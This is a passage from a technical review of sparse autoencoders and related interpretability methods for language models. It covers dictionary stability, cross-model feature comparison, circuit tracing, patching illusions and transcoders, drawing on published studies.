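In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) fitted eight dictionaries to one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. To compare two sizes, they inserted latents from the larger dictionary into the smaller one, a method they call stitching. The reconstruction improved when an inserted latent carried new information, and got worse when the smaller dictionary already covered that information, because it then included the same contribution twice.

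Larger dictionaries contained some latents that closely matched those in smaller dictionaries and some that did not. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary also reconstructed the activations less accurately where "make sure" occurred, with an average error of 3.29 against 2.70 elsewhere, because it had missed some of the information altogether.

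Other latents in the larger dictionaries combined several from smaller ones. To separate these combinations into parts, Leask and colleagues fitted a second dictionary to the latent directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 entries and used about four for each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

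The meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts don't fully account for the latents. Even so, for the same model, a small dictionary can split "Einstein" into several latents while a large one gives it a single latent. Dictionaries of different sizes also can't start from the same random values, but that probably matters little here because these were trained with an L1 sparsity penalty, which gives good agreement between runs.

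Some features recur in dictionaries of different sizes. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 879 had a close match in the smallest. Dictionaries may therefore share a core of features but also contain many that depend on dictionary size.

### Amounts and kinds of text

More text makes individual latents more reproducible, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared dictionaries fitted to 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference fitted to 500 million, using the strict test of Paulo and Belrose. The study gives these shares of matching latents:

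| Model and design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, L1 penalty | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, L1 penalty | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |

Reconstruction levelled off much earlier. The BatchTopK dictionaries for Qwen3-8B recovered 98% to 99% of the loss after 5 million tokens, compared with about 99% for the reference, even though almost none of their latents matched.

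These shares may overstate the agreement between independent runs. The paper prints three matched pairs as examples, and two of them have the same position in both dictionaries, such as latent 2782 with latent 2782. Each dictionary has thousands of positions, so this would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same random values. More text does not remove all instability either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

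The choice of training activations affects the learned features even when the number of activations is the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also tested a rule that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. This rule selected more unusually long activation vectors than random sampling did. It gave higher auto-interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons, although reconstruction was worse. A researcher can therefore get more describable latents from the same model by changing the sample.

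The kind of text used to fit a dictionary can determine whether it contains a particular concept. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, using refusal in a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Arditi and colleagues had already identified a "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues fitted one dictionary to the Pile, a large collection of web pages and other text, and another to logs of conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 latents and used 400 million tokens from the same layer of the same model.

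A single latent from the chat dictionary approximated the refusal direction at least as well as 32 latents from the Pile dictionary combined. The most relevant chat latent was active at the end of harmful requests, while the closest Pile latent responded more broadly to mentions of harm, including words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". This difference was hard to see in standard scores. On chat text, the Pile dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the chat dictionary explained 81%.

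Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests were too rare in the Pile for the dictionary fitted to it to learn a latent for them. They also fitted dictionaries to the base model, before its chat training. The base-model dictionary fitted to chat text reproduced the refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary fitted to the Pile. For this concept, the text used for fitting mattered more than whether the model had chat training.

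Each combination of model and text had only one dictionary, so some of the difference could be due to the random seed. The gap between one latent and more than 32 is probably too large for that explanation, especially since these dictionaries also used the L1 penalty. The refusal direction was present in the activations but the Pile dictionary failed to isolate it, so a missing latent is poor evidence that the model lacks a feature.

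Fitting dictionaries to text the model did not generate may also contribute to disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cho and colleagues in which dictionaries agreed better when fitted to text the model had generated, possibly because other text includes patterns the model never learned to represent consistently.

Once a dictionary is complete, the set of latents active on a word still depends on its context, as in the "yellow shovel" example. Bolik and colleagues used up to five adjectives and measured the loss as a share of the noun's original latents:

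$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|},$$

where $S_0$ is the set active on the noun alone and $S_k$ the set active on it after $k$ adjectives. If 40 latents are active on "shovel" and 10 of them are inactive in "yellow shovel", then $R_1$ is 0.25. Some loss is inevitable in a TopK dictionary that is already using all its latents, because a new one can become active only if another switches off.

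They also compared these sets with human judgements of how typical an item is of its category, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is of birds. The overlap between the latents for "bird" and those for a particular bird was almost unrelated to how typical people considered that bird. It was more closely related to the similarity between the model's activations for the two words. This suggests that the sets reflect the geometry of the activations more than human concepts, but it does not suggest that later layers use that geometry.

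### Different models

Comparing dictionaries for two models is harder, because their activations have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) therefore ran the same text through both models and paired each latent with the one whose activity correlated with it most. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner, which usually left about 20% of the pairs.

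They then tested whether the paired latents had similar geometric arrangements. Let each row of $X$ be a latent's direction in one model, and the same row of $Y$ its partner's direction in the other. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first discards directions with little variation, and then finds weights $a$ and $b$ that maximise

$$\mathrm{corr}(Xa,\ Yb).$$

It repeats this for further pairs of weights and averages the correlations. The average between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents within each model, gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairing. The two models' latents therefore had related arrangements, but their distances matched only loosely.

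Some groups of related latents also matched across models. For 24 latents about emotions in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the SVCCA similarity score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings within the group. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, latents for countries scored 0.39 compared with 0.17, but the difference was not significant with only 21 pairs. Small groups have higher random scores because weights can more easily fit a few points by chance.

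Random pairing is a weak baseline for deciding between data and computation, because it destroys every correspondence between the dictionaries, including those that come from the text. Suppose two encoders multiply the same input $Dz$ by different random invertible matrices, $W_A$ and $W_B$. Their latents have identical activity, given by $z$, so they pair perfectly. Their directions form the rows of

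$$X = D^{\top}W_A^{\top}, \qquad Y = D^{\top}W_B^{\top} = X\,(W_A^{\top})^{-1}W_B^{\top}.$$

Neither encoder has learned anything, but canonical correlation analysis gives a perfect score of 1 if it keeps every direction, because $Y$ is a linear transformation of $X$. Random pairing would give a far lower score when there are many latents.

Real models differ from this example because each has its own embeddings. If both models' embeddings were random, "March" would be no closer to "April" than to any other word, and the two arrangements would be unrelated. Lan and colleagues therefore compared dictionaries for trained Pythia-70M with dictionaries for a copy with random layers but the trained embeddings. The similarity was very low, and only 1% of pairs passed the filters. This comparison gives better evidence than random pairing does that the agreement between trained models depends on what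 their layers have learned.

The dictionaries in that test were poor, however. They were trained on only 100 million tokens, and two dictionaries for the same layer of the trained model, started from different random seeds, had an average similarity of just 0.38, where identical dictionaries score 1. Low similarity between dictionaries for a trained and a random model may partly reflect this. Comparisons between trained models have the same problem. Since dictionaries for the same model can differ, a difference between dictionaries for two models may not come from the models. A cross-model comparison therefore needs repeated runs on each model as a second baseline.

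Shared starting values can make dictionaries look more alike than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Agreement between neighbouring layers in that collection may therefore come partly from the shared seed. The same could apply to agreement between a base model and its chat version, whose activations have the same number of dimensions.

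Gerasimov and colleagues fitted several dictionaries to one randomly initialised GPT-2 and checked whether the dictionaries agreed with each other. Few latents were stable, although detection scores could still be high. The text and the architecture alone therefore don't guarantee the stability they found in trained GPT-2. The dictionary's size may explain the instability in the random model, since 16,384 latents can't represent each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens separately, and different runs may settle on different tokens.

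Even if agreement between models depends on training, it could come from shared data or shared computation. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M were trained on the same corpus with the same objective. English text uses "March" and "April" in similar contexts, so training would tend to place them close together in both models. Their dictionaries could then contain matching month latents even if later layers in one model used a single month feature and those in the other processed each month separately. The dictionaries would also match if both models computed with a month feature, so a match alone can't show whether the models share that computation.

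Newer methods, including crosscoders and universal sparse autoencoders, fit one dictionary to several models at once. This makes shared latents easier to find, but part of the agreement between models comes from the method, because the models no longer have independent dictionaries that could differ.

### Features as descriptions of a dataset

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the model uses a feature. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents sparse features of text embeddings as a toolkit for analysing data. The features split each document's embedding into properties that a researcher can name and compare across collections.

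One use is to generate hypotheses about how language models' answers differ. For xAI's Grok-4, these included that its answers anticipate the user's needs or offer to refine the response (a reported difference of 17.7 compared with a Qwen3 model), discuss its own reasoning or persona (9.7 compared with the same model), and have a conversational tone (4.7 compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro). The study also compares answers to coding problems under an "evaluation prompt" and a "deployment prompt". One hypothesis was that answers under the evaluation prompt include worked traces of an algorithm's intermediate steps.

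Suppose a latent is active on 300 of 1,000 answers from one model and on 120 of 1,000 from another, and its strongest examples all offer to refine the answer. This suggests that the first model makes such offers more often, which researchers can test by reading new answers from both models. If it does, the latent was useful because it was active on the right documents, even if the network that produced the embeddings never used it in any computation.

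A dictionary used to generate hypotheses doesn't have to be unique. A second run might miss a latent that the first found and suggest a different hypothesis, and both hypotheses could be true of the documents. Peng and colleagues cite two of their own 2025 papers on such uses, *Sparse autoencoders for hypothesis generation* and *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Success at discovery shows that some features track real patterns in text, but not whether those patterns came through the model's computation or were simply still visible in its activations.

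## Changing a feature and watching the output

A latent can track a real pattern in text without affecting what the model does next. To test whether a latent affects the output, researchers change it while the model runs and measure the result. These experiments are the main reply to the view that dictionaries only describe the statistics of text. A dictionary is fitted to a layer's activations without using the weights after that layer, so if changing an "Arabic script" latent alters the model's predictions of Arabic script and little else, the text alone can't explain why the latent's effect matches its label.

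### One latent in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues made this argument with several latents from their one-layer transformer. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Those figures describe the latent's input, but the researchers also examined its effect on the output in three ways.

The quickest way uses only the weights. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model the MLP affects the logits almost linearly, so multiplying a latent's direction $d$ by the weights that follow gives its direct effect on every token:

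$$\text{logit weights} = d\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi L\,W_{\text{unembed}} .$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ holds the MLP's output weights, $\pi L$ approximates a normalisation step, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ produces the logits. For the Arabic latent, most tokens had weights near zero, but a small separate group of Arabic characters and tokens that encode parts of them had much higher weights.

A large logit weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on a token's probability. Suppose a latent active at strength 5 has logit weights of 0.8 for an Arabic letter, −0.3 for a full stop and 0 for "the", and the rest of the model gives these tokens logits of −2, 1 and 2. The latent raises the letter's probability from 1% to 48%. But if the rest of the model gives the letter a logit of −12, the letter's probability stays below 0.01% even with the latent.

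Ablation measures the effect on real text. The researchers ran a passage through the model as far as the MLP, subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

In the third test, called pinning, they held the latent at its highest observed value and had the model generate text. The prompt was the numbers from 1 to 10, a sequence the model would normally continue. With the latent pinned, the model instead produced text that matched the latent's description.

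A description of the input alone would miss details about two other latents. A latent for base64 raised the probability of typical base64 tokens, but the increase was more gradual across tokens than for the Arabic latent. Bricken and colleagues suggest this is because a token such as "fr" also occurs in ordinary text, as an abbreviation for French. A latent for DNA sequences was active on the opening marks of "5'-TCT", which are not DNA but usually precede it. Ablating this latent worsened the model's predictions of the letters that followed.

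These results are strong evidence that the latents are connected to the model's computation. In the copy of the model with shuffled weights, descriptions of latents predicted their effects on the output no better than chance, so such a match isn't automatic. But a latent can be connected to the computation without being one of its units. Suppose later weights read a direction $u$, and a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with $u$. Ablating the latent then has 70% of the effect on that reading that ablating $u$ would have, and the output changes in the same way. Ablating a random direction in a large layer would have almost no effect, so the test rules out arbitrary directions but not ones close to $u$.

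Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, is an even less demanding test because the researcher chooses the strength. A direction with a similarity of 0.1 to $u$ can shift the reading by 4 if its strength is 40. But it also moves the activations by about 39.8 perpendicular to $u$, to values the model may never produce by itself. The strength needed to change the output is therefore part of the evidence.

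### Sparse feature circuits

In a deeper model, a latent's effect passes through later layers, so its logit weights are no longer enough. Researchers instead look for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from latents. They fitted dictionaries to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. Each activation vector is then exactly the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error term,

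$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x),$$

and both the latents and the error terms can serve as nodes in a graph of the computation. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

They tested verbs that must agree with their subjects. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", the metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model reads the first phrase but $a$ takes the value it has on the second:

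$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

Measuring this separately for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated it from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient of $m$ at the original value by the change in $a$. It can miss an effect that begins only above a threshold. If $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ and $a$ rises from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at $a = 0$ is 0. The average gradient at ten evenly spaced values from 0.3 to 3 is 0.7, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives an estimate of 2.1. Marks and colleagues used this slower method because the simple one underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

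To evaluate a circuit $C$, they fixed every node outside it at its average value and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node fixed. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. In the reverse test, fixing only a few nodes of the feature circuit was enough to eliminate the behaviour, compared with hundreds of neurons.

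The comparison favours latents partly because a single error node can contain a whole vector of unexplained activity, whereas a neuron is one number. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance fell sharply, so the latents didn't capture everything the later layers needed. The reverse test is fairer because its result held even with all the error nodes left in place. That result is good evidence that the model's grammar depends on directions close to a few latents.

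Their most detailed example was agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must match "athlete". Some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the boundary of the clause and helped carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The circuit was small enough to read, with 86 nodes, but its faithfulness was 0.21, so it explained only about a fifth of the behaviour.

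### Attribution graphs

Anthropic applied a related method to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how to build an attribution graph, which traces how a model arrives at one output on one prompt. They replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of rebuilding activations. They then hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt, and add error terms so that all activations and outputs exactly match the original model's.

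With these parts fixed, every direct effect of one latent on another is linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up the weights along all direct paths between them. The target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Texas" latent receives 1.2 from a "Dallas" latent, 0.3 from a "state" latent and 0.5 from an error node, for a total of 2.0. Reversing the sign of the "Dallas" latent would lower the total to −0.4 and switch "Texas" off. The graph therefore makes a prediction that researchers can test in the original model. The example also includes an unexplained part, because a quarter of the input comes from an error node.

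A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers remove nodes with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. They then group latents with similar roles by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and from there, together with "capital", to Austin, as well as a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. Inhibiting the Dallas group in the original model made the Texas group less active but barely changed the group for outputting a capital, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the group for outputting a capital but left the Texas group much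 the same.

They also replaced the Texas latents with California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Neither Texas nor California appears in the Dallas prompt, so a latent that only recorded a token's identity couldn't explain this result. This is some of the best evidence that a group of latents can represent an intermediate step in a computation. Some other swaps, where the replacement was not a US state, needed a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit.

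The evidence is more about groups of latents than single latents. As with the RAVEL edits, a group can have the right effect even if none of its latents has the right direction. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became less general as the dictionary grew. The model may have a single unit for saying "during" that the dictionary divides, or it may have several.

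### How often the graphs are right

In their interventions, Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on latents before that layer must match the graph. Because this agreement is guaranteed, they give more weight to changes in the model's output. They chose the labels and groups before measuring these changes, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the result. But in most cases they tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the size of an effect is less informative than its direction.

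Ameisen and colleagues also tested more systematically how well their graphs match the original model. When they ablated one latent and measured the change in another, the graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects. They then made the same change in the original model and in the simplified model behind the graph, and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so even with the best possible rescaling, about 36% of the squared change would remain unmatched. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore useful for predicting nearby effects but are weaker evidence for long chains of steps.

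Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as successes. These examples show that some latents take part in recognisable computations, but we can't use them to estimate what share of a dictionary's latents do, because the prompts were not a random sample and each graph includes only latents that matter for its own output.

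Error nodes can hide most of the mechanism, because they have no incoming edges and no descriptions. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and still left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see that latents related to refusal were active later, but not what had activated them.

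Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows information moving from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why attention selected that word. Attention probably selected it because it followed an earlier "Aunt". The graphs also leave out inactive latents by default, even when suppressing one of them produced the answer.

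The transcoder can also add steps the model doesn't take or remove ones it does. On an analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, dictionaries fitted separately to each layer gave a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. The shorter chain is easier to read, but if the original model reinforces the concept layer by layer, the graph has the wrong structure.

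### Dormant pathways

An intervention can produce the expected output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed this for patching along a direction. In this procedure, researchers run the model on prompts $A$ and $B$, and then give $B$'s activations the value that $A$'s have along a direction $v$ of length one:

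$$x_B' = x_B + \big(v^{\top}x_A - v^{\top}x_B\big)\,v .$$

If the model then answers as it would for $A$, it is tempting to conclude that $v$ carries the relevant information. Two dimensions are enough for a counterexample. Let $x_A = (1,0)$ and $x_B = (-1,0)$, and let later layers read only the second coordinate. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts but has no effect, while the second could have an effect but never varies. Neither is useful by itself. Patching along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, however, gives

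$$x_B' = (-1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1) = (0,1).$$

The difference in the first coordinate has moved into the second, and the output changes. Replacing all of $x_B$ with $x_A$ would not change the output, because the second coordinate would stay at zero.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands over a bottle of milk, the model names Mary as the recipient, partly by using the order in which the names first appear. They searched for the direction that most changed the model's preferred name when they patched in its value from a sentence with the names in the other order. They did this in the hidden layer of one MLP and in the residual stream, then removed the part of each direction that later weights cancel out. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct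 name. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction worked mainly because of a part that has no influence on the output, as in the two-dimensional example. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction in an MLP whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks, and attention heads already known to carry this information wrote to it. They therefore recommend patching at points that all the information must pass through, such as the residual stream, and checking more than the final output.

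They expect the illusion to be common wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream, though they demonstrated it only on this task and on factual recall. Dictionary latents are probably less vulnerable than directions found by searching for an effect. An autoencoder fitted to the two-dimensional example would not learn $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, because the activations never vary along the second coordinate. Ablating a latent removes only what was present, whereas pinning it at its maximum, or inhibiting it below zero as in the Dallas experiments, pushes activations outside their usual range and could activate a dormant pathway. Successful ablation on ordinary text is therefore better evidence that the model normally uses a latent than successful steering is.

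An ablation that has no measurable effect is harder to interpret. The model may use a latent even if removing it alone changes nothing measurable, as with the two nodes that copied the same input. Méloux and colleagues recommend richer and more targeted interventions in such cases. One example would be removing several components together.

### Maps that fit random networks

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a whole algorithm. A researcher proposes the algorithm's intermediate variables and looks for a map between them and the network's activations. The researcher then replaces a variable's value in the algorithm, replaces the matching part of the activations, and compares the algorithm's output with the network's. If the outputs always agree, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. The share of outputs that agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

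*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this test is uninformative without limits on the map. Under fairly weak assumptions, a suitable map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer gives different inputs different activations and that each layer can be set to produce any output. The map can then identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that give that answer, while the network merely stores the input.

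Such maps can be learned in practice. On the task of choosing between two names, a flexible nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models, which can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors, accuracy exceeded 80% on random networks.

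One reply is to allow only linear maps that rotate or reflect the activations. These maps came close to full accuracy only in the trained Pythia model, and their accuracy improved roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the restriction in general, because a network may store some information nonlinearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task.

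Testing on new cases is a further safeguard. A map that captures how the model represents the order of names should work for unfamiliar names too, but the learned map failed when the training and test prompts contained different names. Combining linear maps, new test cases and a comparison with random networks would exclude most of the known failures, but it wouldn't guarantee a unique explanation.

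Sparse dictionaries avoid much of this problem because each latent writes a single fixed direction and the autoencoder has no information about the algorithm researchers later propose. Researchers regain some freedom when they choose and group latents to fit a particular explanation. A fair control would allow the same number of attempts with another dictionary, such as one with random directions.

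### Latents compared with simpler directions

If latents are the model's units, they should be good tools for controlling it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared them with directions built from labels. They used the same task of choosing between two names in GPT-2 small. For each property of a prompt, such as which name comes first, they averaged the activations of all prompts with a given value and subtracted the overall average. They could then change the property by subtracting one of these directions and adding another:

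$$x' = x - u_{\text{old}} + u_{\text{new}} .$$

This single exchange was used to edit either the order of the names or the correct name, meaning the one the model should predict. For both, it gave the same prediction more than 80% of the time as substituting activations from a real prompt with the new value. Dictionaries fitted to prompts from the task did worse. Changing up to six of their latents could edit the order of the names, but could edit the correct name only slightly. With dictionaries fitted to general web text, edits often required changing 32 or more latents, and sometimes replacing nearly everything the latents contributed.

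Trained task dictionaries controlled the model much better than versions with frozen random directions. But those frozen versions performed about as well as the fully trained dictionaries for web text. The researchers did not tune their autoencoders thoroughly, so later dictionaries might do better. The labelled directions also had an advantage, because the researchers built them for the exact properties being tested.

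Latents have done better when nobody knows in advance which property matters. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from text in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its accuracy was 61.9% for profession and 87.4% for gender, so it had mostly learned gender. A person read the descriptions of the latents the classifier relied on and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for profession rose to 88.5%, and accuracy for gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. The best comparable edit with neurons reached 75.5% for profession. After retraining, the edited classifier reached 93.1% for profession, about the same as one trained on balanced data.

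Good results on one task may not carry over to others. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that sparse autoencoders often fail to generalise.

A feature's usefulness for controlling the output is only indirect evidence about the model's computation. The labelled directions controlled GPT-2 well, but they are averages, and an average can combine several units that the model uses separately. A latent might also match one of the model's units and still be poor at changing a property people care about, if the model divides that property differently. Poor control counts most against the stronger claim that a dictionary contains the model's own units for a task. If changing one simple property takes dozens of latents, the dictionary has probably not isolated the unit the model uses for it.

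Makelov and colleagues also studied an attention head that uses both names in the sentence. Removing either name from the head's input changed the model's output by about the same amount, yet the dictionaries learned clear latents for many of the names in one role and few in the other. The names they represented well had slightly longer directions in the activations. When the researchers artificially shortened those directions, the dictionaries learned more latents for the other names. The larger activations had largely kept the dictionaries from learning latents for names that mattered about as much to the output.

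## Methods that build the computation into the decomposition

Squared reconstruction error depends on the size of the activations along a direction, not on how the direction affects the model's computation, which is why the dictionaries in the name task neglected names with smaller activations. Several methods try to correct this by fitting the decomposition to more than the activations of a single layer. They use the model's output, the function a layer computes, the links between latents at two layers, or the weights.

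### Preserving the output

Braun and colleagues took the simplest step in 2024, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They kept the sparse autoencoder but trained it to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activations. If $p$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and $\hat p$ is the distribution once the reconstruction has replaced the activations, the loss is

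$$\mathcal{L} = D(p, \hat p) + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

$D$ is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Leaving out a direction that varies a lot but never affects the output no longer increases the loss. These end-to-end dictionaries preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary dictionaries did, with fewer latents both in total and on each input.

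Matching the output is a loose constraint because later layers might produce the right prediction from a poor reconstruction through a pathway they don't normally use. Braun and colleagues therefore also tried a version that had to reproduce the activations of later layers. Neither version solves the colour-and-shape problem. The factored and composed dictionaries both reconstruct every object exactly, so $D$ is zero for both, and the sparsity penalty still selects the "red square" latent.

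### Imitating a layer

A transcoder, the kind of dictionary behind the attribution graphs, predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the version that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, tested, training minimises

$$\lVert m(x) - t(x)\rVert^2, \qquad t(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 ,$$

where $m$ is the MLP. This helps with one of Apollo Research's examples. Three hidden neurons computed $x^2$, and only one direction in their activations reached the next layer. A transcoder for that layer has to predict only the result, so it has no reason to represent the other directions.

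A transcoder's latents can still reflect the statistics of the data rather than the layer's computation. Suppose a layer only rotates its input, so $m(x) = Rx$, where $R$ is a rotation. Rotating a dictionary along with the activations leaves its error and its active latents unchanged, which is also why a rotation was useless as a null model for dictionaries. The transcoder's best solution is therefore the ordinary autoencoder's best solution with rotated directions. It will contain latents for whatever sparse structure the data has, even though the layer treats every direction alike.

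Paulo and colleagues also tried a skip transcoder, which adds a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to $t(x)$. For the rotating layer, setting $W_{\text{skip}} = R$ gives a perfect prediction with no latents active, so the problem disappears in this case. A real MLP isn't a pure rotation, but the skip term can still compute the linear part of its output.

On Pythia-160M, with 32 of 32,768 latents active, the average fuzzing score was 74.6% for autoencoders fitted to the MLP's output, 85.4% for transcoders and 86.4% for skip transcoders. Substituting the reconstruction raised the model's loss by 1.10%, 1.23% and 0.73%, respectively. Skip transcoders also did better on both measures for Gemma-2-2B. These gains are clear, but fuzzing only tests whether an explanation matches when a latent is active, and latents in random networks also score well. Feature absorption was about as common in transcoders as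 in autoencoders, so imitating the layer doesn't remove the distortions caused by sparsity.

### Sparse links between latents

A transcoder doesn't constrain how the features that enter a layer relate to those that leave it. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted one dictionary to an MLP's input and another to its output, and penalised dense connections between them. Their measure of connection is the Jacobian, a table of slopes. The entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output latent $i$ changes when input latent $j$ changes slightly. The loss is

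$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| ,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output and $k$ is the number of active latents in each dictionary.

With 32,000 latents on each side, the table has about a billion entries for every token. But a TopK dictionary with $k = 32$ has only 32 active latents, and Farnik and colleagues define the function between the dictionaries so that inactive latents have a slope of zero. That leaves $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries to compute. For an MLP of the form $W_2\,\phi(W_1x)$, leaving out its offsets, they are

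$$J = E_y\,W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(W_1\hat x)\big)\,W_1\,D_x ,$$

where $D_x$ holds the directions of the active input latents and $E_y$ holds the encoder rows of the active output latents. Training the pair took 72 minutes on a small model, against 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

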